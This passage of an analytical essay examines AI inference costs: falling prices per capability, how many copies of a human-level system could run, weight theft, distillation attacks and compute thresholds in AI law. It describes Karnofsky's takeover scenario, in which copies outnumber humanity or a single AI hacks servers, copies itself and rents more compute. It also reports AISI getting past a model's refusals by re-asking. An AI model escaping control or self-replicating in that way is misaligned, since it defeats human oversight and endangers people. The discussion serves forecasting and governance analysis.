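| o3 with six attempts | $26 | 50 times | 23 times |

The first row mostly shows how wasteful the expensive run was, since the extra spending added only 12 points. Gundlach and colleagues put that run's cost at about $3,000, which would still mean the price fell about a thousandfold a year.

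The second row is a better guide, although it probably understates the fall. Its older model, o3, scored more than 20 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a model cheaper than Gemini could presumably match o3's score. The six-attempt o3 run used about 330,000 tokens per puzzle, at roughly $80 per million. Even if Google charged a tenth as much per token, 52 cents would buy only 65,000 tokens, slightly more than o3 used per attempt. Gemini therefore probably needed far fewer tokens, as well as cheaper ones. As with the scores, some of the improvement may come from training on similar puzzles.

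### A $50,000 task two years later

Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, but at first this costs $50,000.

| Fall in price per year | At first | After one year | After two years | Time until it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | $50,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | 29 months |
| 10 times | $50,000 | $5,000 | $500 | 20 months |

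The price of a capability might fall faster soon after it is first reached. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that, in Emberson and Roodman's data, the cost of a new level of performance initially fell 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year), slowing to 32% a quarter (about fivefold a year) after two years. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, but they didn't test this.

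Meanwhile, the best results keep getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on each of their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The companies were using larger models and longer reasoning on the same tests, so longer tasks can't explain the increase.

The price of a given result can keep falling while the cost of record results rises, but ordinary users then fall further behind the frontier. Suppose this year's record costs $500 per task, a customer can pay $50, and prices for a given result fall tenfold a year. The customer waits a year for that result. If next year's record costs $1,500 per task, the customer waits about 18 months for it, and so gets the two advances about 18 months apart, although the frontier reached them 12 months apart. If the cost of a record instead rises tenfold a year, the customer gets them two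 years apart, which is half the frontier's pace.

Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. The effect was much smaller on the AIME and SWE-bench Verified. High inference costs could therefore slow progress for people with fixed budgets while the best models improve as fast as before, but the size of the slowdown varies a lot between tasks.

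### Whether a cheap model can really do the same work

These estimates assume that two models with the same benchmark score are equally useful. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere. It also thinks a model probably has to be above a certain size to be a good general-purpose agent, however well it is trained. If so, the price of agent work could start to fall more slowly even while the price of answering exam questions continues to drop.

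Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that Luna, on its highest setting, matched the benchmark score of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's March flagship, about four months later at a thirteenth of the price per token. A company that switched from GPT-5.4 to Luna would save that much only if Luna used about as many tokens and could handle the company's own work.

The evidence is weakest for long software projects like the one in Epoch AI's $50,000 example. Emberson and Roodman's five tests include no such projects, and the SWE-bench estimate is too uncertain to make up for that. Customers don't keep switching to whichever model is cheapest, so they save less than the estimates imply.

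### Chips may not keep up with demand

Prices could also stop falling if the world runs short of chips. The Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, they could produce about 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request. The estimate drops to 500 million per second with 128,000 tokens of input, which long coding sessions can easily reach.

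Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The higher figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply for requests with long inputs.

Epoch AI expects capacity for a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use has been growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, demand that started at a tenth of capacity would catch up in a little over two years. But the token counts don't show which models produced the tokens, and much of the growth may come from small models that need little computation.

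A shortage wouldn't necessarily make AI worse for everyone. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and companies to reserve them for valuable work such as programming, while most people use smaller models that keep improving. Anthropic has already reduced usage limits at busy times. A shortage matters to Ord's argument because the newest capabilities could stay expensive for longer as buyers compete for the chips needed to run them.

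### Who will pay while it is still expensive?

Ord and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the effect of a higher cost per question in the comments on Ord's essay about RL. Ord thought people would have to pay far more for each question, because having more customers or more questions can't cover the higher cost of each one. Kokotajlo expected people to pay that much for longer and more valuable tasks, and thought AI would still be cheaper than hiring a person.

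Ord thought this would be hard with consumers, many of whom pay about $1 a day. The thousandfold increase in inference needed to match one of the old jumps between GPT models would cost them $1,000 a day. He thought most people would pay at most about $10 a day in the near future, or perhaps $30 if they came to spend as much on AI as on a car.

Going from $1 to $10 a day would pay for the first tenfold increase in inference. The remaining hundredfold would have to come from lower costs. Ord assumed that efficiency improves about threefold a year, so this would take about four years. It would take just under three years at fivefold a year and two years at tenfold. The faster rates may be more appropriate, since subscribers pay for results rather than a set number of tokens. But those rates come from benchmarks, and a new capability may not get cheaper as quickly.

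Firms already spend much more per person than consumers do. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or very roughly $60 per employee per day at the prices Epoch AI used for Apple. By comparison, even OpenAI's $200-a-month subscription costs less than $7 a day.

This supports Kokotajlo's prediction for programming, which Ord had already named as a possible exception. But it doesn't show that firms will pay 100 times more per question, because the engineers may be asking far more questions. To test that, we would need to know what firms pay for similar pieces of work over time.

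Revenue figures have the same limitation. OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled each year, growing almost as fast as the cost of training frontier models, which Hindustan Times says has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The revenue growth could come from more customers, heavier use or higher spending on each task, and only the last would answer Ord's objection.

The companies are investing as though demand will keep growing. According to Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, Alphabet plans $195–205 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres and computing. If the price of existing capabilities keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, people will have to use them five to ten times as much each year to keep the revenue from them constant. Revenue will grow only if use rises even faster, or if the companies offer new capabilities that customers will pay more for.

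## How many copies of an expensive system could be run

The cost of running an AI also determines how many copies of it can work at once. This matters most for the first human-level system, one that can do almost anything a person can do from a computer. If its developer can start a hundred million copies in the week it finishes training, the economy and AI research could change very quickly. With only a thousand copies, most people might not notice at first.

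### The argument for hundreds of millions of copies

Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, and once training ends the developer can use them to run the model. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out what this could mean in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Using a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that a human-level system arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 operations to train, and uses 10^14 operations a second when it runs. The rest is a single division:

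copies = available compute ÷ compute per working copy

Dividing 10^30 by 10^14 gives 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years. The compute that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the training run took three months, the same chips could run four times as many copies at once.

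Karnofsky wanted to show that AI no smarter than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. He thought the number of copies would keep growing, because they could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip.

Other forecasts use similar reasoning. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents", soon running at more than ten times human speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicting that the resources used for training could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute. A million copies at that speed do as much thinking as 50 million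 at human speed, so counts of copies are comparable only if the speeds are the same.

### A cheap and an expensive system on the same hardware

If each copy needs 100 times more compute, Karnofsky's 300 million copies become 3 million. If each needs 1,000 times more, they become 300,000.

A "copy" here has to mean enough compute to do one person's work at one person's pace, because counting the sessions running at once can be misleading. Suppose a model needs a chain of thought 100 times longer to do a person's job. The developer may still be able to run almost as many sessions at once, but each takes 100 times as long to finish its task. If the model instead makes 100 attempts in parallel, it finishes sooner but takes up 100 sessions. In both cases the hardware completes a hundredth as many tasks.

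The same calculation can be done in dollars. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. The next table shows how many full-time workers, at 2,000 hours a year each, a human-level system could match if Anthropic spent that whole budget on running it.

| Cost of an hour of human-level work | Full-time workers matched by $40 billion a year |
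|---|---|
| 10 cents | 200 million |
| $10 | 2 million |
| $100 | 200,000 |
| $10,000 | 2,000 |

The top and bottom rows use the two prices from Ord's 80,000 Hours interview. The second and third rows show the cheap system if it needed 100 or 1,000 times more inference.

### Why expensive copies could mean a slower start

Ord treats the number of copies as one of the main influences on how much a new model affects the world on the day it is ready. In his paper for Forethought, he calculates that if developers get their next gains from 100 times more inference instead of more pre-training, they can immediately use the new model on only 1% as many tasks.

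The number of copies would also grow more slowly afterwards. Ord points out that if human-level AI costs much less than human labour, its owner can use the profits to rent more chips, run more copies and earn still more. Suppose customers pay $50 for an hour of human-level work. If the AI costs 10 cents an hour to run, the revenue from one hour pays for 500 more. At $10 it pays for five more, and at $100 for only half an hour. The owner of a $100-an-hour system would lose money on this work, so the number of copies would grow only if costs fell or the owner found work worth more than $100 an hour.

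Some people on LessWrong have made a similar argument for a slower "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from human level to transforming the world. Karnofsky's scenario needs an enormous number of copies, which they say seems much less plausible if the first human-level systems cost as much to run as o3 did in its most expensive test, about $3,000 a puzzle. A person who solved one of those puzzles every five minutes would solve 24,000 in a working year. At $3,000 each, $40 billion buys about 13 million solutions, or about as many as 560 people would produce in a year.

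### Why a small number might be enough

The effect might not last. Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved the same puzzles for 52 cents each. At that price, $40 billion a year would match the work of 3.2 million people instead of 560. Costs might fall more slowly for real jobs, but a system that is at first too expensive to run in large numbers may not stay that way for long.

Another objection is that running many copies is itself a form of inference scaling. A company can use the same compute to run a thousand copies normally or one copy that works a thousand times longer on each problem. If the copies are already as good as typical people without the extra inference, the company will choose the single copy only when it expects better results, so running fewer copies doesn't make the company less powerful. The objection is weaker in the case Ord describes, where the system reaches human level only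 with the extra inference, because the company then can't use the same compute to run many capable copies instead.

Expensive copies may also be fast. A large model might write 100 tokens a second all day, while a person, on a rough guess, thinks at about one token a second for eight hours. At those rates, the model produces 300 times as many tokens a day. It could use 100 times as many tokens as a person on the same problem and still finish in a third of the time. If it needed 1,000 times as many, it would take a little over three times as long as the person, unless it could split the work among parallel sessions.

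The most serious objection is that a few copies may be enough if an AI company puts them all to work on AI research, including ways of making the system cheaper to run. Situational Awareness puts the research and engineering staff of a leading AI lab at a few hundred people. At $100 an hour, the budget in the table would pay for copies matching 200,000 workers, and even at $10,000 an hour it would pay for copies matching 2,000. The company couldn't spend its whole budget on copies, because the experiments would need chips too, but a tenth of the budget would still match 20,000 workers at $100 an hour.

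Ord's conclusion is therefore more convincing for the wider economy than for the AI companies. The public could see a gradual start while research inside those companies was already accelerating.

Cold Takes also considers a world in which people deliberately run only a few human-level AIs. Karnofsky worries that even one could break into other people's servers, copy itself, and make money to rent more servers. High running costs would make this harder. A hacked data centre with 1,000 chips could run 20,000 copies if each chip can run 20, but only 20 copies if each copy needs 50 chips.

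### Epoch AI's estimate of agent capacity

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, ask how many of today's agents the world's new chips could run, rather than starting from the compute needed to train a hypothetical system.

Memory is one limit on how many copies of a system can be run. Chips store intermediate results for every token in a model's context so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Long sessions can therefore fill a chip's memory before they use up its processing power. The fast memory that AI chips use is also in short supply. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips bought more than 90% of it by value in 2025.

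Li and Bye used projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make, measured in Nvidia GB300 equivalents. They multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run at once. Epoch AI gives the result as 33–171 million simultaneous agents using frontier models.

Li and Bye count each uninterrupted session as one agent, and have in mind the kind of model that powers Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent supplies as many hours as 4.2 employees. The whole range is equivalent to about 140–700 million full-time employees. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, and that these would supply as many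 hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

Karnofsky reached similar-looking figures by counting the human-level workers that one developer could run with the compute used for a single training run. Li and Bye count sessions of existing models running on all the new hardware the industry adds over three years, with none set aside for training or experiments. They note that delays in building data centres could keep some of the chips idle.

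A session also isn't the same as a worker. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee. If matching one person's hourly output takes several sessions' worth of compute, the estimate falls accordingly.

| Sessions needed to match one person's hourly output | Workers matched at any moment | Full-time employees matched over a week |
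|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33–171 million | 140–700 million |
| 100 | 330,000–1.7 million | 1.4–7 million |
| 1,000 | 33,000–171,000 | 140,000–700,000 |

The table is too optimistic if extra sessions or longer thinking can't bring a model up to a person's level, and many of the fixed models in the previous tests stopped improving before they reached it. The table could also be too pessimistic, because agents often work much faster than people, so one session might do several people's work on tasks the agent handles well.

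The number of sessions per chip is uncertain and depends on how much text each agent keeps in its context and how long users will wait for a response. Benchmarks such as Artificial Analysis' AA-AgentPerf replay the steps of real coding agents and count how many agents a system can serve at acceptable speeds. Epoch AI's index of chip performance assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens in its context and adds about 1,000 new ones per request. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a GB300 achieved only about half the output that the index predicted in a check using the open-weight model Kimi K3. The October estimate used measured serving speeds, so it may not be too high by the same amount.

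The agents might not be cheap, either. Li and Bye estimate that using only 20% of the compute to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year. That works out to between $9 and $90 per agent-hour, depending on how the ends of their ranges are paired, and the upper figure is more than many employees earn.

By comparison, the leading AI companies' annualized revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Li and Bye therefore think the industry could end up with more agents than customers want to pay for. Spare chips would make the arrival of a human-level system more sudden, because its developer could rent them immediately instead of waiting for new ones.

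### How long a shortage of copies would last

Even a system that needs 100 times more inference will eventually run in large numbers if hardware capacity keeps growing and each task keeps needing less compute. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while its peak computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Much of the difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which suit long sessions unusually well.

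Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The Russian report says that moving from Nvidia's H200 chip to the GB300 raised modelled capacity per chip eightfold, while the next step, to the VR200, should raise it only about 2.2-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the total computing power of newly sold chips grows about 2.5-fold a year.

The next table shows how long the number of working copies would take to grow 100-fold or 1,000-fold. The last two rows assume that better models and software cut the compute per task threefold a year, in line with the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that excludes the effect of cheaper chips.

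| Growth in hardware capacity per year | Fall in compute per task per year | Time to 100 times as many copies | Time to 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 times | None | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 4.6 times | 3 times | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |

On these assumptions, a 100-fold increase in inference delays large-scale use by about two or three years, giving researchers and governments that long to study the system first. The delay would be shorter if the first copies found much better ways to run the system, or if the developer already had far more chips than it needed for its other models. It would be longer if chip production stalled, or if customers kept wanting the newest and most expensive version.

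## What inference costs do to weight theft and open release

A model's weights are files that anyone with a copy can run without the developer's permission. They are the product of expensive training, so AI companies try hard to protect them. But a thief has to pay for inference just as the developer does. If a model does its best work only when each task gets a lot of compute, stealing the weights doesn't provide the compute needed to use it fully.

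In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord imagined that training compute stays near GPT-4's level while inference per task grows a hundredfold. In that case, stealing the weights would save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year. A thief who used the model as widely as people use today's leading models would spend far more than that on inference. Shortly after o3 appeared, AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd similarly argued on LessWrong that expensive inference would make weights a less attractive target, because few thieves could afford to run the model at full strength.

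In February 2025, Ord wrote that rapid inference scaling would "lower the importance" of securing weights. In the October version for GovAI, he softened this to "somewhat lower" and added a warning that some kinds of misuse could become easier.

### What different thieves gain

How much a thief saves depends on how often they want to run the model. Suppose training cost $100 million and each run at full strength costs $1,000.

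| Thief | Spending on inference | Runs | Share of the total cost that theft saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | $1 million | 1,000 | 99% |
| Company | $1 billion | 1 million | 9% |
| State with its own data centres | $10 billion | 10 million | 1% |

Ord's argument is strongest when the thief is a company. The company would save 9% of its costs, but would then have to sell a stolen model without being caught.

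A state may care less about the savings. It might want a capability its own developers can't yet match, and it already has the chips to run the model. High inference costs would limit how many tasks it could run at once, but ten million runs a year are enough for a great deal of espionage or weapons research.

The small group couldn't have trained the model at any price, so it gains the most from having the weights, relative to what it could do alone. It is probably also the least able to break into a well-defended AI company. It is more likely to get a capable model after someone else leaks the weights or a developer publishes them than by stealing them itself.

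All three could instead pay the developer to use the model, at a similar cost per run. Stealing the weights lets them avoid the developer's safeguards and monitoring, and nobody can ban them. Expensive inference doesn't reduce this advantage, because a paying customer would have to cover it too.

### When one success is enough

In the GovAI paper, Ord warns about people who need only a few good answers, such as information that would help them obtain a chemical or biological weapon. They can spend heavily on each task without a large total bill. If extra inference improves performance, more models become good enough for their purpose.

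At $1,000 a run, $1 million buys 1,000 runs. If the price of the same capability falls five- to tenfold over a year, $1 million then buys 5,000 to 10,000 runs. The next table shows the chance of at least one success, assuming the runs are independent.

| Chance of success per run | 1,000 runs | 5,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
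| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A success is useful only if the group can recognise it. Hackers can test an attack on their own copy of the software, so they can tolerate many failures. Someone trying to make a weapon might need slow and dangerous experiments to learn which of a thousand answers was right. If the model can't do the task at all, more runs won't help.

The table also overstates how many runs a group could afford if it kept using the same stolen model. Much of the fall in prices comes from newer models that are smaller or reason more briefly. Cheaper chips alone cut costs by about 30% a year, which would raise the number of runs from 1,000 to only about 1,400. To get 5,000 or more, the group would have to improve the stolen model or switch to a newer one it could download.

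Inference is already affordable for some attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study of security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but hadn't yet sent to users. In the study, GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

### Making the stolen model cheaper to run

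Someone who holds the weights can also train the model to reason more briefly, or distil it into a smaller one, and then pay much less for every later task. They can also read its full chain of thought, including any part the developer hides from customers, and use it as training data.

This would still be expensive if the useful answers needed a huge amount of inference. DeepSeek used about 600,000 correct solutions to train R1. That many would cost $600 million at $1,000 each, but $60,000 at 10 cents each. Inference costs therefore protect the most expensive results much better than they protect ordinary reasoning.

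If developers improve performance through longer reasoning instead of more weights, they may make theft easier, because the files are smaller. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, copying it would take about 28 hours, which gives the company's security staff some time to notice. Copying a model with 32 billion weights would take less than an hour.

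Ord's argument also assumes that most of the extra inference happens after training, when people use the model. If a company uses it inside the training loop, the weights contain the gains from that inference and a thief doesn't have to pay for it again. A language model that improved the way AlphaGo Zero's network did would be a more valuable target than today's models, especially if the company hadn't released it and outsiders could get it only by theft.

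### How far open-weight models lag behind

Ord expects expensive inference to make open-weight models less attractive to ordinary users, who have to pay for it themselves, and less dangerous overall. He again makes an exception for people who need only a few answers.

The danger of open release also depends on how capable the published models are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index, a gap of about 7 points. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points.

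AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of closed models released earlier. Epoch AI published its own comparisons that autumn, one on hacking and another on reading photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Test | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
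| AISI, hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of AISI's range, but the tests are different, so it doesn't show that the lag has widened again.

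All these estimates of the lag might be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public benchmarks with private ones, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of four months could rise to nearly eight. The post also gives a reason why private tests might exaggerate the gap. Testers often run open-weight models through outside companies, some of which may serve a slightly worse version.

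If open-weight developers remain four to eight months behind, someone who steals the best closed model today will have it roughly that long before anyone can download something similar. That is long enough to do serious harm, but it also gives people who defend computer systems time to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses. AISI warns that open-weight developers may not match the unusually large gains in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

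A test of a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, supports that warning and suggests that a small gap on a broad index can hide a large one on the hardest tasks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, reports that Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 163 for Claude Fable 5. Five points is about four months of progress at the recent rate. But when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser, it did far worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

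Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Firmer refusals wouldn't help much, because anyone with the weights can often train them away. The developer also can't withdraw a published model, so one that is too expensive for most criminals to run today will still be available when chips are cheaper.

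The models AISI tested were inexpensive to run. At list prices, a hacking run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In the same comparison between DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5, DeepSeek cost $0.28 and Opus cost $12.50. At GLM-5.2's price, $1 million would cover attempts at about 160,000 such tasks. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so the real costs may have been different.

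### Whether the lag grows with the inference budget

Ord's argument would be stronger if open-weight models fell further behind as everyone used more inference compute. We might expect the gap to grow, because newer models tend to keep improving up to larger budgets and the best open-weight models perform like slightly older ones. Only AISI seems to have published a comparison at more than one budget, and its results are mixed.

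AISI first gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI then raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, so raising the limit twentyfold had no visible effect on the lag.

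This test is coarse because closed models come out months apart, so a small change in the lag might not change which closed model is the closest match. AISI also added 26 tasks when it raised the budget, which makes the two results harder to compare.

The lag was longer on AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. It finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking.

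AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The ranges also differ from the short tasks in more than budget. GLM-5.2 might have stalled because it couldn't perform one particular step, or because it is worse at carrying out a long plan. In the first case, a larger budget might not have helped.

A better test would run open and closed models on the same long tasks at several budgets and record the cost of each run. If the lag grew from four months at $10 a task to a year at $1,000, expensive inference would be holding back people who rely on open-weight models. The only hint of this so far comes from longer tasks, and it did not appear when AISI raised the budget on short ones.

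### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also distil some of a model's abilities without its weights by collecting many of its answers, ideally with the chain of thought included.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' outputs. Anthropic made larger accusations against Alibaba later in the year.

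| Anthropic's disclosure | Company it blamed | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million |

Lawfare reports that the June figure, from a letter to US lawmakers, covers 22 April to 5 June. The September figure covers May to July, according to ThePrint, so the two overlap and can't be added together. The September figure came out alongside Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

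Anthropic's account shows how people can copy a model's reasoning without seeing it. DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the steps that might have led to it. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which provides the checker that RL training needs in subjects where code can't check the answers. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

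The cost of inference does little to discourage copying on this scale. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges used 2,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, the total would be about $3 million. Long programming sessions use far more tokens, so the true cost could be many times higher, but the copier pays it once and keeps what the new model learned.

American security agencies have gone further than Anthropic. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists six Chinese companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their AI development. It links distilled data to particular models, such as Claude Fable 5 data to Kimi K3, and concludes that distillation let the companies develop their models much faster and more cheaply.

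The advisory says DeepSeek's copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models copied in that period. China rejects the accusations. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the companies' counts, and that nobody can tell from benchmark scores how much of China's progress came from copying rather than its own engineering. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors.

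If copying through distillation did contribute a lot, better protection against it might lengthen the open-weight lag, since several of the accused companies publish their weights. It would probably not stop their progress. Distillation seems to have limits, and The Decoder suggests it may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse on difficult attacks than its general scores imply.

Developers can ban suspicious accounts, hide more of the reasoning, or subtly alter answers to make them less useful for training, as the agencies recommend. But foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Banning the buyer's accounts wouldn't prevent this, because the buyer doesn't need to query the model.

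## What inference scaling does to compute thresholds and other oversight

A training compute threshold is a legal rule that applies to an AI model once its developer has used more than a set number of operations to train it. Training compute suits lawmakers because a developer knows it in advance. The company has to reserve chips before training starts, and it can estimate the total from the number of chips (N), how long they run (L), their top speed (H) and the share of that speed they achieve (U):

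C = N × L × H × U

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an example using Nvidia's H100 chip, with a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 2,600 chips for 90 days. Few companies can afford that, so the rule does not affect most AI developers.

But two models with equal training compute can differ greatly in ability if one user spends $1 on a task and another spends $1,000. In his paper for Forethought, Ord suggests a rule of thumb for comparing them:

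effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

The main AI laws set their thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 10^24 is below them. If someone runs that model with 10,000 times the usual inference, the formula gives 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with nearly 10^27 operations, which is above both thresholds. Ord notes that someone with only a few important tasks could use an even larger multiple. However, the formula fails once the model stops improving with more inference.

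### What the laws count

The EU has the lowest of the main thresholds. Under the current text of the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

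| Law | Training compute | Revenue at which a developer has extra duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | 10^25 operations | None | Enforceable since 2 August |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million a year | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | $500 million a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer by how much it had spent on training compute. Lawmakers replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

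In California, developers must add the compute used for any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications to that of the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The list doesn't mention compute used to generate training data. The European Commission's guidelines tell developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including any used to update the weights, though they don't name RL. Developers must also count compute used to generate training data that isn't public. If they generate 100 samples and keep the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

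Under these rules, much of the training loop counts toward the EU's total, but generating data takes little compute. Suppose a model with 100 billion active weights writes 600,000 solutions, as many as DeepSeek used for R1, at 9,000 tokens each. At roughly two operations per weight per token, this takes about 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. A company using this model would have to generate about 50 trillion tokens to reach the threshold through data generation alone.

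When developers distill a large model into a smaller one, they also don't have to count the compute that trained the large one. A company could spend 10^26 operations on a model it never sells, then use that model's answers to train a small one whose own total is below 10^25. The rules might still cover the small model, because the Commission can classify a model by its capabilities, whatever its training compute. New York's original law explicitly covered some distilled models, as JD Supra describes. The final version probably doesn't, since it follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

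A company that adds inference compute to another developer's model may have no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that firms that only use, host or build on other companies' models aren't frontier developers in New York. A firm could run thousands of agents on someone else's model, get capabilities the developer never tested, and still fall outside the definition.

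### MIRI's analysis

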